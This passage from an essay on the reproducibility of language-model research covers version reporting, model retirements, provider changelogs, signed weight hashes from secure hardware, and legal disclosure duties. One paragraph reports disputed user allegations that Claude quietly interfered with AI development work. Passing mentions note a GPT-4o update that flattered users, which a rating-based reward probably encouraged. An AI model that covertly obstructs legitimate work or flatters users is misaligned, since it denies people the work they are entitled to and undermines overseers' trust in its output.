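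Medical research has the same problem. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published through 2024 and found that 27.6% gave the exact model version, 35.8% the date of access and 41.1% the full prompts. A reporting guideline published in July 2024 made little difference at first, with 26.6% of studies giving the version before it and 28.7% after. But the review covered only five months after the guideline, and many researchers who published in those months had probably finished their work before it appeared.

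Reporting has improved in some respects. According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), the share of papers that reported generation settings rose from 31.2% in 2023 to 57.8% in 2025. In the same field, however, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that fixed model identifiers were missing more often than before.

One review seems to contradict the others. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* found that nearly all studies specified a model version, although only 13 gave the temperature. The reviewers may have used a looser standard, since some readers consider "GPT-4" a version and others consider it a family of snapshots. The distinction matters when combining studies. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed with a critic of their review of mental health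 research that a label such as "GPT-4" can cover snapshots that behave differently.

Even a study that names its snapshot may soon be impossible to repeat. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. About 42% involved a model that had been retired by publication or would be within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired it. Dong and colleagues found 1,348 papers whose closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had all been shut down.

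Reproducing a study requires the exact model version, but that is far from enough. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce software engineering research that used OpenAI's services. The researchers started with 69 articles and partly reproduced two. Most of the obstacles were common ones unrelated to language models, such as missing files, thin documentation and broken code.

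### Reporting checklists

Several groups have published checklists to fix this. GUIDE-LLM (2026), for behavioral science, has 14 core items that include the model's identity, settings, session history and prompts. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) contains a completed checklist, which includes the model names, access dates and a warning that API aliases may change over time. Even with this information, a reader can't tell which snapshot an alias pointed to unless the provider's changelog shows it.

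Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that includes whether the model has a retirement date and how readers can check the results after that date. They found neither item in four existing checklists, including GUIDE-LLM. To meet the second item, researchers can release the raw answers, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

Their example is a hypothetical study of gpt-4o-2024-05-13, a real snapshot with a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. The study uses 45,000 short requests, which cost about $11.25. A researcher could collect ten times as many answers before the shutdown for little more than $100, which would greatly reduce the uncertainty in any later comparison.

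Researchers fill in this checklist once for each use of a model, so the grader gets its own entry. But the checklist has no item for the returned model name or for fallbacks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the "configured" model name, version and date. In the medical ethics example, the configured name is claude-fable-5-1, although Opus 5 wrote the answer. Anyone who studies expressed values should add the returned name and the fallback record to either list.

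### What providers could supply

Providers already offer parts of what researchers need:

| Measure | Example of current practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A label on every answer | Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that answered | A snapshot name in ChatGPT's menu |
| Changelogs for prompts and routers | Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its apps | Prompts used with web search, and changes to routing rules |
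| Notice before aliases move | Google gives two weeks' notice for its "latest" names | A way to keep using the old version behind OpenAI's chat-latest |
| Experiment labels | Claude Code users can turn off feature flags | The group an account belongs to |
| Longer access to old snapshots | OpenAI's standard notice is six months | A guarantee without exceptions |
| Research access to retired models | Anthropic offers Claude Opus 3 by request | The same for other retired models |

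The most useful addition would be to label every answer with a configuration number that changes whenever the company changes the weights, system prompt, router or serving software. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field did part of this before the company deprecated it. Researchers couldn't tell from the number what had changed, but they could sort their answers by it and see when each account switched.

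A changelog could then explain what each number means. A good entry would give the time, the component, the share of users affected and the purpose, for example: "October 3, 09:00 UTC: new system prompt for Instant, all users by October 5, meant to shorten answers." An experiment label could be a code such as "group 7B", which wouldn't reveal to participants what the company was testing.

### Which promises companies have kept

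In May 2025, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not". At the end of the same post, it promised only to "try" to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI has kept this promise only in part. It announced four new snapshots behind chat-latest between May and August 2026, and it published test results for its October 2025 update on emotional distress. But an OpenAI employee wrote in February 2026 that the changelogs leave out some small changes. OpenAI could reply that a prompt edit or an A/B test is not a model update, but that reading would make the promise much less useful to researchers. Outsiders can catch OpenAI breaking the promise, but they can't confirm that it has kept it, because they can't count the updates it never announced.

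OpenAI gave the standard six months' notice of retirement for the original GPT-5 but only three months for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company doesn't explain whether that exception applies to these snapshots or whether it classes them differently.

Anthropic promises less notice, at least 60 days for publicly released models, but every retirement on its deprecation page meets that standard. Claude Haiku 3 and Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. A two-year study of one Claude model therefore needs a plan for losing access partway through.

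In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retirement and preserve a report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the promises excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

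Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is following through. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, which retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paid users can still select it, and researchers can request it on the API. Anthropic has not promised the same access to other models, and requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, have failed since November 30, 2026.

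I know of no sign that Anthropic has deleted any weights, but nobody outside the company can check. Saved weights don't help researchers who can't prompt the model. Anthropic hopes to make its old models available again someday, but the weights alone wouldn't be enough to repeat a test done in the Claude app.

A more recent promise, that Claude's apps show a notice and a label for every fallback, is in dispute. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that in late November some users accused Claude of interfering with AI development work without any notice. The earlier hidden Fable 5 safeguard makes the accusation easy to believe, but the users' evidence is mostly poor results, which could also be ordinary model failures. Wright could not tell whether the behavior was related to Anthropic's documented safeguards.

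### Signed statements from secure hardware

A label under an answer is only the company's word. Cai and colleagues recommend backing it with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. In Cai and colleagues' design, the check works roughly like this:

1. The provider runs the model inside a protected virtual machine, connected to a graphics chip with similar protection.
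2. At startup, the hardware measures the core of the operating system by computing its hash, a long number that changes if any part of the software changes. A startup program then checks the rest of the disk.
3. The program that runs the model computes a hash of the weights and checks that it matches the one for that model name.
4. The hardware signs a report of its measurements, and the program creates an encryption key that identifies it.
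5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published software, and uses the key to confirm that the connection leads to that program.

If everything matches, the user has strong evidence that a known program is answering with a particular set of weights. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model from its public file. Outsiders have no such file for a closed model, so the check can show only that the name still leads to the same weights as before, which is often enough for someone looking for a change.

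During the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a signed hash of the weights would have changed as the update reached each user, then changed back after the rollback if OpenAI restored the identical file. It would not have changed when OpenAI edited the system prompt on April 27. It also would not have shown that the new weights flattered people, or that a reward signal based on user ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. Retraining a model and lowering its precision both produce a new hash, and the size of the difference between two hashes doesn't indicate how much the model changed.

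商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, describes calls for every answer to come with a signed statement listing the model's identifier, its numerical precision, and hashes of its weights and system prompt. A researcher could then distinguish a new mix of known models from new weights or a new prompt, even if the answers looked identical. Saved memory, search results and anything else outside the statement could still vary, and a researcher couldn't tell from the hashes why someone had made a change.

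Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on one H100 chip:

| Measurement | Unprotected | Protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

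They argue that the last row matters most to providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. A 3% loss is modest, but the largest models run across many chips, and this experiment doesn't show how large the loss from protection would be there.

The method also requires providers to publish the program that runs the model, though not the weights. Many companies may refuse, since fast serving software is a competitive advantage. And users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company.

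### Legal duties

The main laws on advanced AI cover documentation and new releases more than changes to the model behind an existing name. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and supply it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Neither duty requires providers to tell the public each time an alias is pointed at a different model.

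Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the earlier documentation until ten years after the model's release. These records could help a regulator reconstruct a change, but the code doesn't give outside researchers access to them.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. 商傳媒 reports that this could apply to a company that discloses a model swap only deep in its documentation, but this is a possible interpretation, not a ruling. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. An edited system prompt or an adjusted router probably wouldn't qualify.

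Model identity can also matter in court. 商傳媒 notes that US evidence rules require a party to identify the system that produced electronic evidence. A lawyer whose AI tool used a router may be unable to do so, so law firms have reason to keep the same records as researchers.

### Why providers disclose so little

Companies sometimes need to make a change without advance notice. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce flattery, waiting two weeks to give notice would have prolonged the harm. A company can still disclose an urgent change by adding a dated entry to its changelog an hour after making it.

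Cost is a better argument against keeping old models available. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. But researchers don't need constant access. Opening a retired model for one week a year would take about 2% of the serving time of keeping it available all year, plus the work of setting it up. Labels and changelogs cost far less than either option.

Disclosure can also help attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data that distillers extract from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Distillers often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and they would benefit from knowing exactly how Anthropic detects them. A changelog can omit the detection methods and still give the date, the models affected and the general subject. Anthropic did much the same when it announced its August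 update to the biology classifier.

Finally, more notices could confuse people. Someone asking about a restaurant has little use for a configuration number, and users would soon ignore warnings if they got one for every small edit. The company can put the number in an API field or behind a "details" button, where researchers will find it and other users can skip it.
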